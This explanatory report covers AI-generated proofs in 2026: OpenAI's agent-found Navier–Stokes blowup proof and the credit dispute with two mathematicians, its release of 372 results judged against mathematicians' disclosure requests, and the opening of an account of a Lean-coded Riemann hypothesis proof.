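The main drawback of OpenAI's early warning was that nobody outside the company could judge the claim. AISI's test came 116 days later, and until then readers had to rely mainly on OpenAI's description of attacks on products it would not name. OpenAI could have reduced this problem without helping attackers by stating which of the two conditions worried it, how many systems its experts had tested and when it expected to publish the results.

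## OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof and the dispute over credit

On 8 September 2026, five days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. A stronger model, which OpenAI had not released, produced the result. The proof settled one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Outsiders could check the proof the same day, but they could not check how OpenAI had found it. Two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, had been using OpenAI's tools on closely related problems, and Buckmaster asked publicly whether their unpublished work had contributed to the proof.

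### What OpenAI proved

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid, which they treat as a continuous substance rather than a collection of molecules. With suitable units, they read:

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u + ∇p = Δu + f, with ∇ · u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point and time, p is the pressure, and f is an outside force such as gravity or the push of a propeller. The term (u · ∇)u describes how the fluid carries its own motion along, which can concentrate that motion in a small region. Δu describes viscosity, the internal friction that evens out differences in velocity. The second equation means the fluid cannot be compressed.

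Mathematicians did not know whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth or can develop a blowup, in which the speed at some point grows without limit in a finite time. A real fluid cannot do this, so the equations stop describing reality where a blowup occurs.

The official description of the prize problem accepts a proof of any one of four statements as a solution. Statements A and B say that a smooth flow with no outside force stays smooth forever. Statements C and D say that a flow can break down even if it starts smooth and the force on it is smooth. A and C concern unlimited space, while B and D concern space that repeats periodically. OpenAI proved C and D. In its construction, a smooth force acts on a fluid initially at rest, and the fluid reaches infinite speed in a finite time while its total energy stays finite.

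Proving option C does not disprove option A, because a fluid's motion might always stay smooth without an external force even if a carefully designed force could make it break down. OpenAI therefore solved the problem as officially stated, but left open whether breakdown can happen without such a force. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, describes the forced version as less interesting and probably much easier.

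The problem was still hard because the force had to stay smooth. One can pick any flow that blows up and define the force f as whatever balances the equations, but f usually becomes infinite too, so the force itself causes the blow-up. The proof needed a flow whose enormous terms cancel so precisely that the remaining force is smooth. OpenAI's solution is a vortex that spirals inward and stretches into a thin strand as it speeds up.

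The strategy came from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Spain. As Tao (2026) explains in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, it starts with a smooth flow and its force, then adds a rapidly varying correction that makes the flow more extreme but barely changes the force. With repeated, ever finer corrections, the flow may blow up in the limit while the force remains well behaved. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, by 2023 the two had used such corrections to produce a blowup in a version of the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. But their force was rough, and the prize problem requires a smooth one.

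OpenAI released the proof both as a paper and as about 230,000 lines of Lean. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Hansen et al., 2026) argues that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. A mismatch would be a fault in the paper, or at least in the claim that Lean had checked the paper's argument, but it would not undermine the theorem, because the Lean proof does not depend on the paper. In November, mathematicians at Fudan University published a self-contained proof of more than a hundred pages, *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (2026), so readers no longer depend on OpenAI's version.

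A Lean check confirms that a proof is correct but gives little insight into the mathematics. Two weeks after the announcement, mathematicians told NPR that the proof was not teaching them much, as Brumfiel (2026) reported in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*. Tao had already written that solving such problems is only a proxy for understanding, and 25 Fields medallists, including Tao, made the same point in a joint statement on 11 September.

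### A search across many problems

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the fullest description of the run. The company had been training the new model since 28 August, the day it restarted the large run it had paused after the Hugging Face incident. On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, and they began testing the model on all the open ones and a few other famous problems.

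The model worked as a system of agents that could run code, read a stored copy of the web and send messages to others in their group. The group that solved Navier–Stokes had about 10,000 agents running at once. It reached a proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started, and Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it.

Work on Navier–Stokes used about 130 billion of the 300 billion output tokens used for all the problems. The 130 billion is 1,300 times the limit AISI set for one attempt at its cyber ranges in April. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimated the computing cost at several million dollars. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, Willison (2026) calculated that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at Astra's public prices, which puts the Navier–Stokes share at about $6.5 million.

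OpenAI changed the set-up as results came in. Its staff gave the four official options to separate groups of agents and also set some easier problems. After about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents had proved that the Euler equations can blow up with no outside force, which OpenAI wrote up separately in *Finite Time Blowup for the Euler Equation*. Staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler proof. This last stage took at most about 38 of the 88 total hours. During the run, OpenAI also switched to a version of the model that had trained for longer. It used Codex, its coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them with the others.

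In this search, unlike in a benchmark, OpenAI could decide where to spend its budget after seeing which problem looked promising. If a group of agents has a 1% chance of solving a problem and 100 such groups try independently, there is a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. The best result from such a search shows that a system can sometimes solve a problem of that difficulty, but not how likely it is to solve the next one.

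The number of attempts the agents made does not affect whether the proof is correct. But OpenAI did not say how many groups worked on Navier–Stokes or how many produced wrong proofs. It reported no solution to the other five open Millennium problems, but this is weak evidence that the agents could not solve them, because staff took agents off those problems after a couple of days.

The result also shows what a whole system can do, including its staff and a budget of millions of dollars, so a customer with one copy of the same model could not expect to match it. The unit distance disproof in May was better evidence of what a single model can do, because OpenAI reported that the model had produced the mathematics in one attempt.

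### From 15 August to 8 September

Buckmaster is a professor at New York University who studies fluid equations, and Alpöge is a mathematician at Anthropic. Buckmaster described their work as a personal collaboration that involved neither employer. For about a year they tried to extend Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's method to smooth forces, using Claude and Codex heavily. Each column of this table follows that side's own account, except that Buckmaster is the source for the messages of 3 and 4 September.

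| Date in 2026 | Buckmaster and Alpöge | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 15 August | Obtain blowup with a smooth force for the Euler equations and the related Boussinesq equations | |
| 22 August | Verify the proof in Lean | |
| 28 August | | Begins training the new model |
| 1 September | | Hears the rumour and launches its agents |
| 3 September | Buckmaster writes to an OpenAI mathematician about a rumour that Anthropic has solved a major problem | The mathematician asks for details and offers computing power |
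| 4 September | Buckmaster puts off a meeting until the following week | Asks to meet that day |
| 5 September | | Agents reach the Navier–Stokes proof |
| 6 September | Buckmaster speaks to OpenAI twice | Finishes the Lean check and proposes a coordinated release |
| 7 September | Release three papers just before midnight | |
| 8 September | | Holds a press call and publishes the proof |

OpenAI's dates are consistent, since 88 hours before any time on 5 September falls between the morning of 1 September and the morning of 2 September. But its post omits the messages of 3 and 4 September. OpenAI wrote that it "reached out" to the pair after completing the project, which gives the impression of no earlier contact. By Buckmaster's account, he had written to the company while its agents were still searching, and the reply he quoted did not mention that the agents were working on the problem.

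Buckmaster and Alpöge had planned to spend weeks making their proofs readable. After the calls on 6 September, they rushed out papers on the Euler equations, the Boussinesq equations (for fluids driven by differences in density) and the equation for fluid seeping through a porous material. Buckmaster apologised for the Euler paper, which he said "can only be described as AI slop". *Extending the Córdoba-Martínez-Zoroa IPM Blow-Up to Uniformly Space-Time Smooth Forcing* (2026), the paper on porous media, discloses that most of its text was written with Claude and Codex, and promises that the Lean files will follow shortly.

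Before OpenAI's announcement, Tao thought the pair's method would very likely extend to Navier–Stokes. The pair also believed they had proved blowup for a version of Navier–Stokes with weaker friction, but Lean had not finished checking the proof.

OpenAI described its result to reporters on a call before publishing the proof. The Next Web's *The mathematicians published machine-checkable proofs* contrasted this with the two mathematicians' release. The gap lasted only hours, but the first journalists to cover the story had no proof to show a specialist. OpenAI had finished its Lean check two days earlier, so it could have published the files before the call.

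### The offers of 6 September

Both sides agree that OpenAI proposed coordinating the announcements. OpenAI says the rumour led it to believe that the pair had also solved Navier–Stokes, so it offered a simultaneous release that would recognise their priority. It then learned that their result concerned the Euler equations with a force. OpenAI also says it offered to show them its prompts and, later, the proof.

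Buckmaster described two proposals, both of which he declined. In the first, the pair would post their Euler result and OpenAI would post its Navier–Stokes result the next day. In the second, Buckmaster alone would write the Navier–Stokes paper and acknowledge that OpenAI's model had solved the problem.

Buckmaster alleges that Bubeck twice pushed to leave Alpöge off the paper because Alpöge works for Anthropic. Bubeck responded that "false and inflammatory allegations" were circulating, without giving specifics, according to eChai's *The Navier-Stokes Week* (2026), a dated collection of posts by the people involved. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the company had offered Buckmaster lead authorship of a rewritten proof and had found it difficult to offer Alpöge the same. Altman also said Alpöge had been unwilling to talk to OpenAI, while Buckmaster says Alpöge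 turned down a private conversation and referred the company to him.

Alpöge's exclusion is therefore not really in dispute, although Bubeck's part in it is. The exclusion is hard to defend as a matter of academic credit, because Alpöge had done as much as Buckmaster to earn a place on any paper that recognised their earlier work. His employer is irrelevant to that.

Buckmaster also says that when he threatened to go public, Bubeck asked, "Why would you ruin your career?" Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* reports this as an allegation. No independent account of the calls has emerged to confirm the remark or its tone.

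### What OpenAI said about human input

OpenAI's first descriptions of the run made it sound simpler than it was. According to Buckmaster, Bubeck told Alpöge that OpenAI had used "very little human input", and Buckmaster heard on the first call that OpenAI had simply given the model the problem statement. As Bubeck's colleagues sent him corrections during the call, it emerged that a whole team had worked on the problem and tried several approaches.

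OpenAI's own post supports Buckmaster on this point. Staff chose the easier problems, picked Navier–Stokes as the most promising target, and gave agents the Euler proof. The successful group also received ideas that Codex had gathered from other groups. The agents that found the proof therefore had much more to work from than the problem statement.

Even so, perhaps no person supplied a mathematical idea. OpenAI says the follow-up prompts drew on the agents' own intermediate results, and agents had also produced the Euler proof. But, as in First Proof, somebody had to judge which ideas deserved more attention. OpenAI has not explained how much of this judging its mathematicians did and how much they left to Codex.

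The paper gave more credit to the people involved. The European Mathematical Society (2026) noted that the paper lists OpenAI as its only author but acknowledges the work of mathematicians and AI models together. On X, where far more people saw the news, OpenAI (2026) credited "around 10,000 coordinating AI agents". One post in that thread said that a fluid can develop a singularity but did not mention the outside force, which the full announcement explains.

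### Whether the pair's work influenced the proof

The pair's work could have influenced OpenAI in two ways. Its researchers might have heard which approach the pair was using and pointed the agents towards it, or the model might have learned from drafts the pair had typed into Codex.

Buckmaster found the choice of approach suspicious. He knew of almost nobody else attacking the prize problem through a smooth force, and he did not think a model would choose that approach within a few days of being given the problem statement. Bubeck denied any influence, telling reporters, "We did not use their prompt or proofs to prompt our models," according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*.

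OpenAI's explanation is plausible. Options C and D mention a force, so a team that tries all four options would consider using a force even without a tip. The papers by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa were public, and OpenAI's paper cites them. OpenAI's Euler proof also needs no force, so the agents cannot have copied it from the pair's Euler proof, which does need one.

Accounts differ on whether rumours could have guided OpenAI towards its proof. Elliot Glazer of Epoch AI tried to trace the rumour and found that none of the OpenAI employees spreading it could name a source outside the company. He later heard that the original rumour was that Claude had proved Navier–Stokes "true", meaning that fluids stay smooth. That version would have steered OpenAI away from looking for a blowup. Buckmaster, however, said Alpöge had received tips that information about their progress had reached OpenAI. The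 economist Kevin Bryan, who defended the company against the charge that it had trained on the pair's drafts, wrote that it had chosen its approach partly because of rumours about a strategy. All of these accounts are second-hand, and OpenAI has not published the messages in which its staff discussed the rumour.

Even a false rumour that somebody has solved a problem could be useful, because a mathematician who believes it has much more reason to spend millions of dollars on the problem. Altman admitted this when he wrote, "We were curious if ours could do it too." Willison compared this to computer security, where a rumour that a program has a flaw can be enough for someone else to find it with AI agents.

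It is harder to determine whether OpenAI used the pair's drafts. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told reporters that no person or AI system had searched user data to solve the problem. His statement covers whether agents looked up the pair's files during the run, but not whether the model had trained on them beforehand. OpenAI wrote that it considered it unlikely, but could not rule out, that "de-identified data derived from their usage" had helped improve its models. Buckmaster wrote that he did not know whether OpenAI had used their data and was not accusing anyone.

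The dates do not exclude the possibility that the new model learned from the pair's drafts. The pair had their main result 13 days before OpenAI says it began training the model, and they had been putting drafts into Codex throughout the project. eChai's *The Navier-Stokes Week AI* (2026) records that Buckmaster publicly questioned the 28 August date. If OpenAI began from an existing model, the date is also weak evidence of what that earlier model had learned.

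Comparing the proofs cannot settle the matter either. Bubeck said the Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's, while Altman thought the approaches looked different. The proofs could be similar because both build on the work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Even if they differ, the drafts could have influenced the model, since training on them might only have made it more likely to try a smooth force.

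It would help a great deal to know whether Buckmaster's and Alpöge's sessions were eligible for training, which OpenAI could report with their permission. According to Axios, OpenAI's policy is not to train on enterprise customers' data by default, and to let people with personal ChatGPT accounts opt out. Buckmaster paid for the tools from his research funds, but his statement does not mention what kind of accounts he and Alpöge had or whether they had opted out. If none of their sessions were eligible, and OpenAI had followed its policy, the suspicion would be much weaker.

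Two other researchers, Andreas Thom and Gábor Kun, have raised the same worry. They believe that OpenAI's Astra absorbed their ChatGPT discussions of a group theory problem, which OpenAI then included among ten results it announced in August, according to Torres (2026), in *No. 025*. Torres sees a pattern in the two cases, which goes too far because nobody has shown in either case that the data reached the model. The cases still show why a promise not to look at a researcher's files is not enough. A mathematician with an unfinished proof also needs to know whether the company will train on it, and "used to improve model performance" is too vague to answer that, as Willison complained.

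### Priority and an unreleased model

Buckmaster and Alpöge published the first proof of blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force, which OpenAI acknowledges. OpenAI then published the first proof of blowup for Navier–Stokes. Much of the credit for both results belongs to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, whom Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official problem description, called the heroes of the story.

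The independence of OpenAI's result is much harder to establish. In a dispute between two mathematicians, each can produce notebooks, drafts and letters. For a model, the equivalent records are its training data, its prompts and the agents' messages, and OpenAI holds all of them. OpenAI offered to show the pair its prompts, but the pair were parties to the dispute, and the prompts would not show what the model had learned in training.

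If the model were public, other mathematicians could give it the official problem statement many times and count how often it tried a smooth force. They could also test whether it recognised ideas that appeared only in the pair's drafts. Tests on a later release would be less useful, because OpenAI was still training the model and the pair's papers are now on the web. An outside examiner with access to the version that ran in September could still do these tests. OpenAI allowed a similar outside review after the Hugging Face incident, so it could allow this one.

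Mathematicians can protect their priority more easily than they can prove that somebody else's work was independent. On 22 August, Buckmaster and Alpöge could have published a cryptographic hash of their Lean file, as Anthropic did for unpublished software flaws, and then kept polishing the papers. A hash would not have stopped OpenAI from announcing first, and it might have started rumours of its own.

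### The unforced result of 20 November

On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge announced the stronger result that OpenAI had left open. They proved that solutions to the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations can blow up even when no outside force acts on the fluid. Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis the same day.

The method differed from the one behind the September results. Tao (2026) explains in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that they first used a computer to build an approximate solution that repeats its shape at smaller and smaller scales as it nears the blowup. They then proved that an exact solution exists close to the approximate one. Mathematicians had long considered this a likely route to the theorem.

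The pair again relied heavily on AI, and they released a Lean library of about 600,000 lines, more than twice as long as OpenAI's. They had not released the numerical part of the proof when Liu described it later that month. With Matei Coiculescu, they also published a readable proof of blowup for the Euler equations without a force, a result OpenAI's agents had proved in September. Tao found that paper easier to follow than the Navier–Stokes paper. He thought the general strategy of the Navier–Stokes paper was clear, but that it still needed work to become a properly written proof.

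## OpenAI's release of 372 mathematical results at once

On 6 October 2026, four weeks after its Navier–Stokes proof, OpenAI published 372 more results from the same unreleased model. Since June, mathematicians had issued three public appeals about how AI companies treat their field. The last, issued a week before OpenAI published the results, detailed what a company should publish with each proof.

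### What mathematicians had asked for

Alper, Barany and colleagues (2026) published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* on 2 June. They had drafted it over eight months, after a conference at Leiden University. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed it.

Most of its recommendations concern mathematicians' own conduct. Authors should disclose the software and computing resources they used, search for the earlier work behind a result, and take full responsibility for their proofs and citations. Only people should receive credit. Mathematical societies should insist on peer-reviewed publication, which press releases and blog posts cannot replace, and nobody should train models on authors' work without their consent. Mathematicians' collaborations with companies should meet at least these standards. Alper and colleagues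 conceded that mathematicians have little say in corporate decisions.

On 11 September, 25 Fields medallists signed *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They objected that companies rush to announce solutions without leaving time for a proper write-up or for citing earlier work. They also warned that mass-producing true-or-false answers could destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop. They made no itemised demands, but asked mathematicians, companies and society to address the problem urgently. The statement gathered more than 7,000 signatures within a week.

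Some mathematicians disagreed. Timothy Gowers explained in a blog post why he had not signed. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind predicted in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that the medallists' objections "will not age well". He argued that ideas of mathematical understanding had changed before. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, for example, fills thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb.

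On 21 September, OpenAI announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that its new model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. The advisory group, known as AGMAI, has nine unpaid members and is based at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. According to AGMAI's page, OpenAI had approached some of the members about setting up an external advisory board, but they chose to form an independent group instead. Martin Hairer, a member who had signed the medallists' statement, wrote in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (2026) that OpenAI's response to that statement had given the first impetus. Two other members, Gowers and Melanie Matchett Wood, were among the nine mathematicians who had vouched for the unit distance disproof in May.

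AGMAI surveyed mathematicians, received more than 600 replies, and published its recommendations on 29 September. In *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), the group asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders cannot use, and set out what they should do if they continued.

If a mathematician fully understands a proof, AGMAI wants that person to publish it in the ordinary way, with a preprint, a journal submission and talks. If nobody understands it yet, the company should search the literature for related ideas, cite them, and have a model rewrite the proof as a conventional paper. For each result, the company should publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of the reasoning, the time taken, the estimated cost and, where possible, a Lean proof. A company that releases many results together should also explain how it chose the problems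 and how many comparable problems its model failed to solve.

### One prompt and about three hours of computing

OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 results, on the code-sharing site GitHub. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026).

Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, as Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. OpenAI wrote in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that each result took, on average, about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro use. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) very roughly estimated this at 1 to 20 million tokens, or $100 to $1,000. The Navier–Stokes search used 130 billion tokens, at least 6,500 times as many.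 The October results are therefore much better evidence than that search of what one copy of the model can do at a price ordinary researchers could afford.

The average covers only the successes. The model attempted 4,000 problems and 372 results were published, so it attempted nearly 11 problems for each published result. If the failures cost as much as the successes, each result cost about $1,100 to $11,000 with failures included. At least one result, about prime numbers, was an exception to the standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues took it to have needed far more than three hours.

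OpenAI published the prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the 372 results. Readers have to trust the company's account of how little help the model received on the other 362.

It is also unclear how OpenAI chose the 4,000 problems. The announcement mentions statistics on the number attempted but doesn't explain how they were selected. Henry Wilton, a mathematician quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), complained that OpenAI had not shared this information. Choosing problems that looked solvable would give a much higher success rate than choosing the most important ones.

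### Results on primes, equations and groups

The most celebrated result concerns the Riemann zeta function. Its zeros, the complex numbers at which the function equals zero, determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The zeros that matter lie in a strip where the real part is between 0 and 1. According to the Riemann hypothesis, they all lie on the strip's centre line, where the real part is 1/2. Until October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a thin region along the strip's edges, which narrows farther from the real axis.

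In a 199-page paper, the model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. The zeros are symmetric about the centre line, so none has a real part below 1/8 either, and a quarter of the strip contains no zeros. The proof also limits the error in the standard prediction of how many primes lie below a number x to roughly x^(7/8). If x has 80 digits, the error has at most about 70 digits. The full Riemann hypothesis would reduce that to about 40.

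Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that a human who did this would win "an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked". Leech and colleagues quote the mathematician Frank Calegari, who called it an intermediate result that "no one ever imagined would be proved without also getting RH [the Riemann hypothesis]". The paper presents its contribution more modestly, as a way to make two existing methods work together. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) noted that none of the 372 results solved a Millennium Prize Problem. The proof of the full Riemann hypothesis came about six weeks later.

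Another paper addresses Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions. An equation such as y² = x³ − 2 can have a whole-number solution, in this case x = 3, y = 5. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no computer program can decide, for every such equation, whether a whole-number solution exists. They had been unable to settle the same question for solutions in fractions. The obvious route was to find a suitable kind of formula that picks out the whole numbers from among the fractions, but nobody had found one. The model's 62-page proof does not need such a formula. However, it relies on two other new papers in the release, and nobody had confirmed either of them by 10 October.

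The release also covered much of group theory, the study of collections of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the rotations of a cube. Xiaolei Wu, who works in the field, wrote that the list contained almost all of its major open problems. One was the Boone–Higman conjecture. It says that a computer can always determine whether two descriptions of operations in a group mean the same operation exactly when the group fits inside a larger group with a finite description and no smaller building blocks. Wu had tried another problem on the list many times with ChatGPT and had expected results like these about a year later.

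### How often the model succeeded

Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reported that OpenAI claimed 372 results that resolve open problems or make substantial progress on them. Leech and colleagues reported that OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63% and special cases for another 27%, and that 42% came with a complete Lean proof.

| What counts as a success | Approximate number | Share of 4,000 problems |
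|---|---|---|
| Any published result | 372 | 9.3% |
| A full solution or a special case | 335 | 8.4% |
| A full solution | 234 | 5.9% |
| A result with a complete Lean proof | 156 | 3.9% |

The 5.9% figure is the best estimate of how often the model solved a problem outright, but it is approximate. OpenAI rounded the number of attempted problems to 4,000 and grouped related manuscripts, so one group may answer more than one problem.

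The announcement also omits how many times the model tried each problem. As in the Navier–Stokes search, repeated tries would raise the chance of at least one success. The phrase "a single prompt" describes the successful run and doesn't rule out earlier failed runs.

Leech and colleagues contrast the 9.3% with a 45% rate from an earlier OpenAI announcement, but they do not explain what the 45% measures. It may refer to the problems behind the September claim of more than 100 solutions. In that case, OpenAI had tried at least about 220 problems by then, and the remaining 3,800 would have produced about 270 results, a rate of 7%. The lower rate in October would then reflect a wider and perhaps less promising set of problems rather than a weaker model. Because the basis for the 45% is unclear, it cannot be reliably compared with either the 9.3% or the 5.9%.

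The earlier GPT-6 Astra solved two of Epoch AI's 68 open Erdős questions in Lean, or 2.9%. The most comparable October figure is the 3.9% with complete Lean proofs. The problem sets differ, and two successes are too few to establish a rate, but this rough outside comparison makes OpenAI's overall success rate look believable.

The Lean figure could refer to the 372 results or to the 722 manuscripts. Leech and colleagues list it among percentages of the 372 problems, which would mean that 156 results have a complete check and 216 do not. If it refers to manuscripts, about 303 have a complete check and 419 do not. Either way, more than half of the release depended on human readers to check it.

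According to Leech and colleagues, nobody had confirmed by 10 October that the Lean statements matched the original problems, even for the checked part. The risk of a mismatch is small for the zeta function result, because its formal statement takes only nine lines and uses the definition from Lean's standard mathematical library, and somebody outside OpenAI had repeated the check. Comparing the statements could take a specialist much longer for a geometry theorem with dozens of new definitions.

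### Three withdrawals and fourteen repairs

OpenAI warned in the repository that results without a Lean proof might contain errors, as Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*. It withdrew three manuscripts the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two used a construction that depended on that argument. One of the three contained a claimed proof of a case of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem.

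By 10 October, 14 other proofs had needed repairs, according to Leech and colleagues. If each was in a separate manuscript, mathematicians and OpenAI had found faults in 17 of the 722 manuscripts (2.4%) within four days. Only three, or 0.4% of all the manuscripts, had faults serious enough to be withdrawn. The true rates are probably higher, because few people could have read more than a handful of the papers by then.

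Leech and colleagues call repairs normal in frontier mathematics but don't give a usual error rate. The error rate in OpenAI's manuscripts would be difficult to compare with that of journal papers anyway, because OpenAI's manuscripts were reviewed and corrected in public. Referees usually spend months on a journal paper, and authors fix many mistakes before it appears, so the published record omits them.

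A better comparison is with OpenAI's own First Proof attempts in February, when one of the six it had favoured proved wrong within days. That is a much higher failure rate, but many specialists were reading those few proofs, whereas in October the same community had hundreds of papers to read. A low number of reported errors after four days may mean that the model had improved, that few people had checked the papers, or both.

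The three withdrawals also show how one mistake can affect other papers in a large release. The Hilbert proof relies on two other papers. If each of the three papers has a 95% chance of being correct, and their errors are independent, the final result has an 86% chance of being correct. Four other papers in the release cite the result on the zeta function, but that result is much safer to rely on because it has a Lean proof.

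### Who pays for the checking

Checking these proofs will cost far more than producing them did. A week of a specialist's time costs more than most of the range Leech and colleagues estimated for the cost of producing an average result, and many of the papers will take longer than a week to read. First Proof had needed 30 specialists to grade the answers to ten problems. Only 78 of the October results are counterexamples, which are often easier to verify because a reader can examine one object. Most of the others are general proofs, which a reader has to follow in full.

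Wilton, who cared about at least a dozen of the problems, expected checking and digesting all the proofs to take months. He found that the write-ups varied "wildly in quality". OpenAI could have done more of this work itself, since AGMAI had pointed out that a model can easily improve its own first drafts. OpenAI promised better citations and exposition in future releases when it announced the results, which suggests that it knew these papers fell short.

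Young mathematicians stand to lose the most, because a doctoral student may spend several years on one open problem and need its solution to earn a degree or a first job. Henry Bradford worried in the Proofs and Prompts collection that talented young people might no longer have a reason to spend years training in mathematics. The Fields medallist Hugo Duminil-Copin also feared that the release would discourage young scholars, according to IBTimes UK's *Fields Medallist Says OpenAI's 700 AI-Generated Maths Papers Have 'Annihilated' His Research* (2026).

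On 22 and 23 October, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard to discuss how to adapt to AI. In Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), they urged universities and funders to put students and early-career researchers first, and departments to give more credit for other kinds of scholarly work as the relative value of solving problems changes. They acknowledged that the new ways of judging research could temporarily increase the burden on faculty. Established mathematicians would have to check AI proofs and redesign hiring while still supervising students.

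Other mathematicians welcomed at least some of the results. Roman Sauer found that two very different solutions used a technique from Sauer's work, and called them "deeply creative". Tim Santens had considered the theorem on the zeta function "complete science fiction". Many earlier papers had proved theorems only by assuming that the zeta function has no zeros in certain places, and some of those theorems now hold without that assumption.

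OpenAI also had strong reasons to publish quickly once it had the results. After its September announcement, anyone working on a famous open problem had reason to wonder whether the model had already solved it. Publication ended that uncertainty 15 days later. A student who learned in October that a problem was solved could change direction instead of spending another year on it. AGMAI also wanted companies to release significant results "as soon as possible", provided they did so responsibly.

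The Association for Human Mathematics (2026) rejected the release altogether. It wrote that mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done", called the publication of more than 700 files a demonstration of power, and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. This objection is mainly to OpenAI's decision to run the model on open problems. Someone who shares it can still believe that OpenAI, once it had the proofs, was right to publish them quickly.

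OpenAI defended the testing by saying that it needs to evaluate its internal models on mathematics to develop tools for scientists. That is a good reason to test on research-level questions, but the questions do not have to be famous open problems. Nobody lost a research project to First Proof's questions, for example, although ten questions are too few to show how a model performs across all of mathematics.

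### What OpenAI supplied

OpenAI said it had drawn on AGMAI's advice, and it did meet several of the requests at least in part.

| AGMAI's request | OpenAI's response in October |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on models outsiders cannot use | Declined |
| Cite related earlier ideas and write conventional papers | Uneven papers, with improvements promised for future releases |
| Use a repository that no AI company controls | Its own GitHub repository, while it looked for a community host |
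| Name the model | Identified only as the internal model behind the Navier–Stokes proof |
| Publish the prompts for each result | Ten of 372 |
| Summarise the model's reasoning for each result | Ten of 372 |
| Give the time and cost of each result | Estimates in terms of ChatGPT Pro use, with an average of three hours |
| Formalise proofs as far as possible | Complete Lean proofs for 42%, with more promised |
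| Say how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | A total of about 4,000 attempted |
| Explain how it chose the problems | No method in the announcement |
| Fund human understanding through independent nonprofits | A promise of workshops, conferences and special programmes, with no amount |

The number of attempted problems was the most useful addition because it let readers calculate a success rate for open problems, which they could not do for the unit distance disproof. Wilton's complaint that OpenAI had withheld its failure rates was therefore partly wrong, although a total for the whole release does not show how the model did in each field or on the hardest problems.

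OpenAI met fewer of the Leiden Declaration's standards. Wilton objected that the company named no human authors and did not submit the papers to journals. Alper and colleagues had reserved credit for people, but they also wanted people to answer for every proof and citation. Omitting names avoids giving anyone undeserved credit, but it leaves no mathematician personally responsible for the errors. The recorded withdrawals and revisions show that OpenAI accepted some responsibility as a company.

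AGMAI cannot compel a company to follow its advice, and some of its requests would have taken longer to meet than the week between the recommendations and the release. But OpenAI could have met the request for prompts almost immediately, because it had already written them. It published only ten, for results it chose itself. With the full set, outsiders could see how much guidance the model received on each problem and try the same prompts on other models.

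## The Riemann hypothesis proof released as computer code

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and a party to the Navier–Stokes dispute, posted a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis. He had worked with the company's model, Claude. OpenAI's model had proved a weak version of the hypothesis about six weeks earlier. Alpöge released his proof as about 17 million lines of Lean code, with no human-readable version. Outsiders confirmed that it was correct within about a day.

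### What Alpöge proved

The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is that all the zeros of the zeta function have real part 1/2, apart from the easily found ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on.

The zeros determine how far the number of primes below x can differ from the standard estimate. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and the estimate is about 130 too high. The hypothesis implies that the error never grows much faster than the square root of x, which is 1,000 when x is a million. A zero off the line would eventually cause much larger errors.

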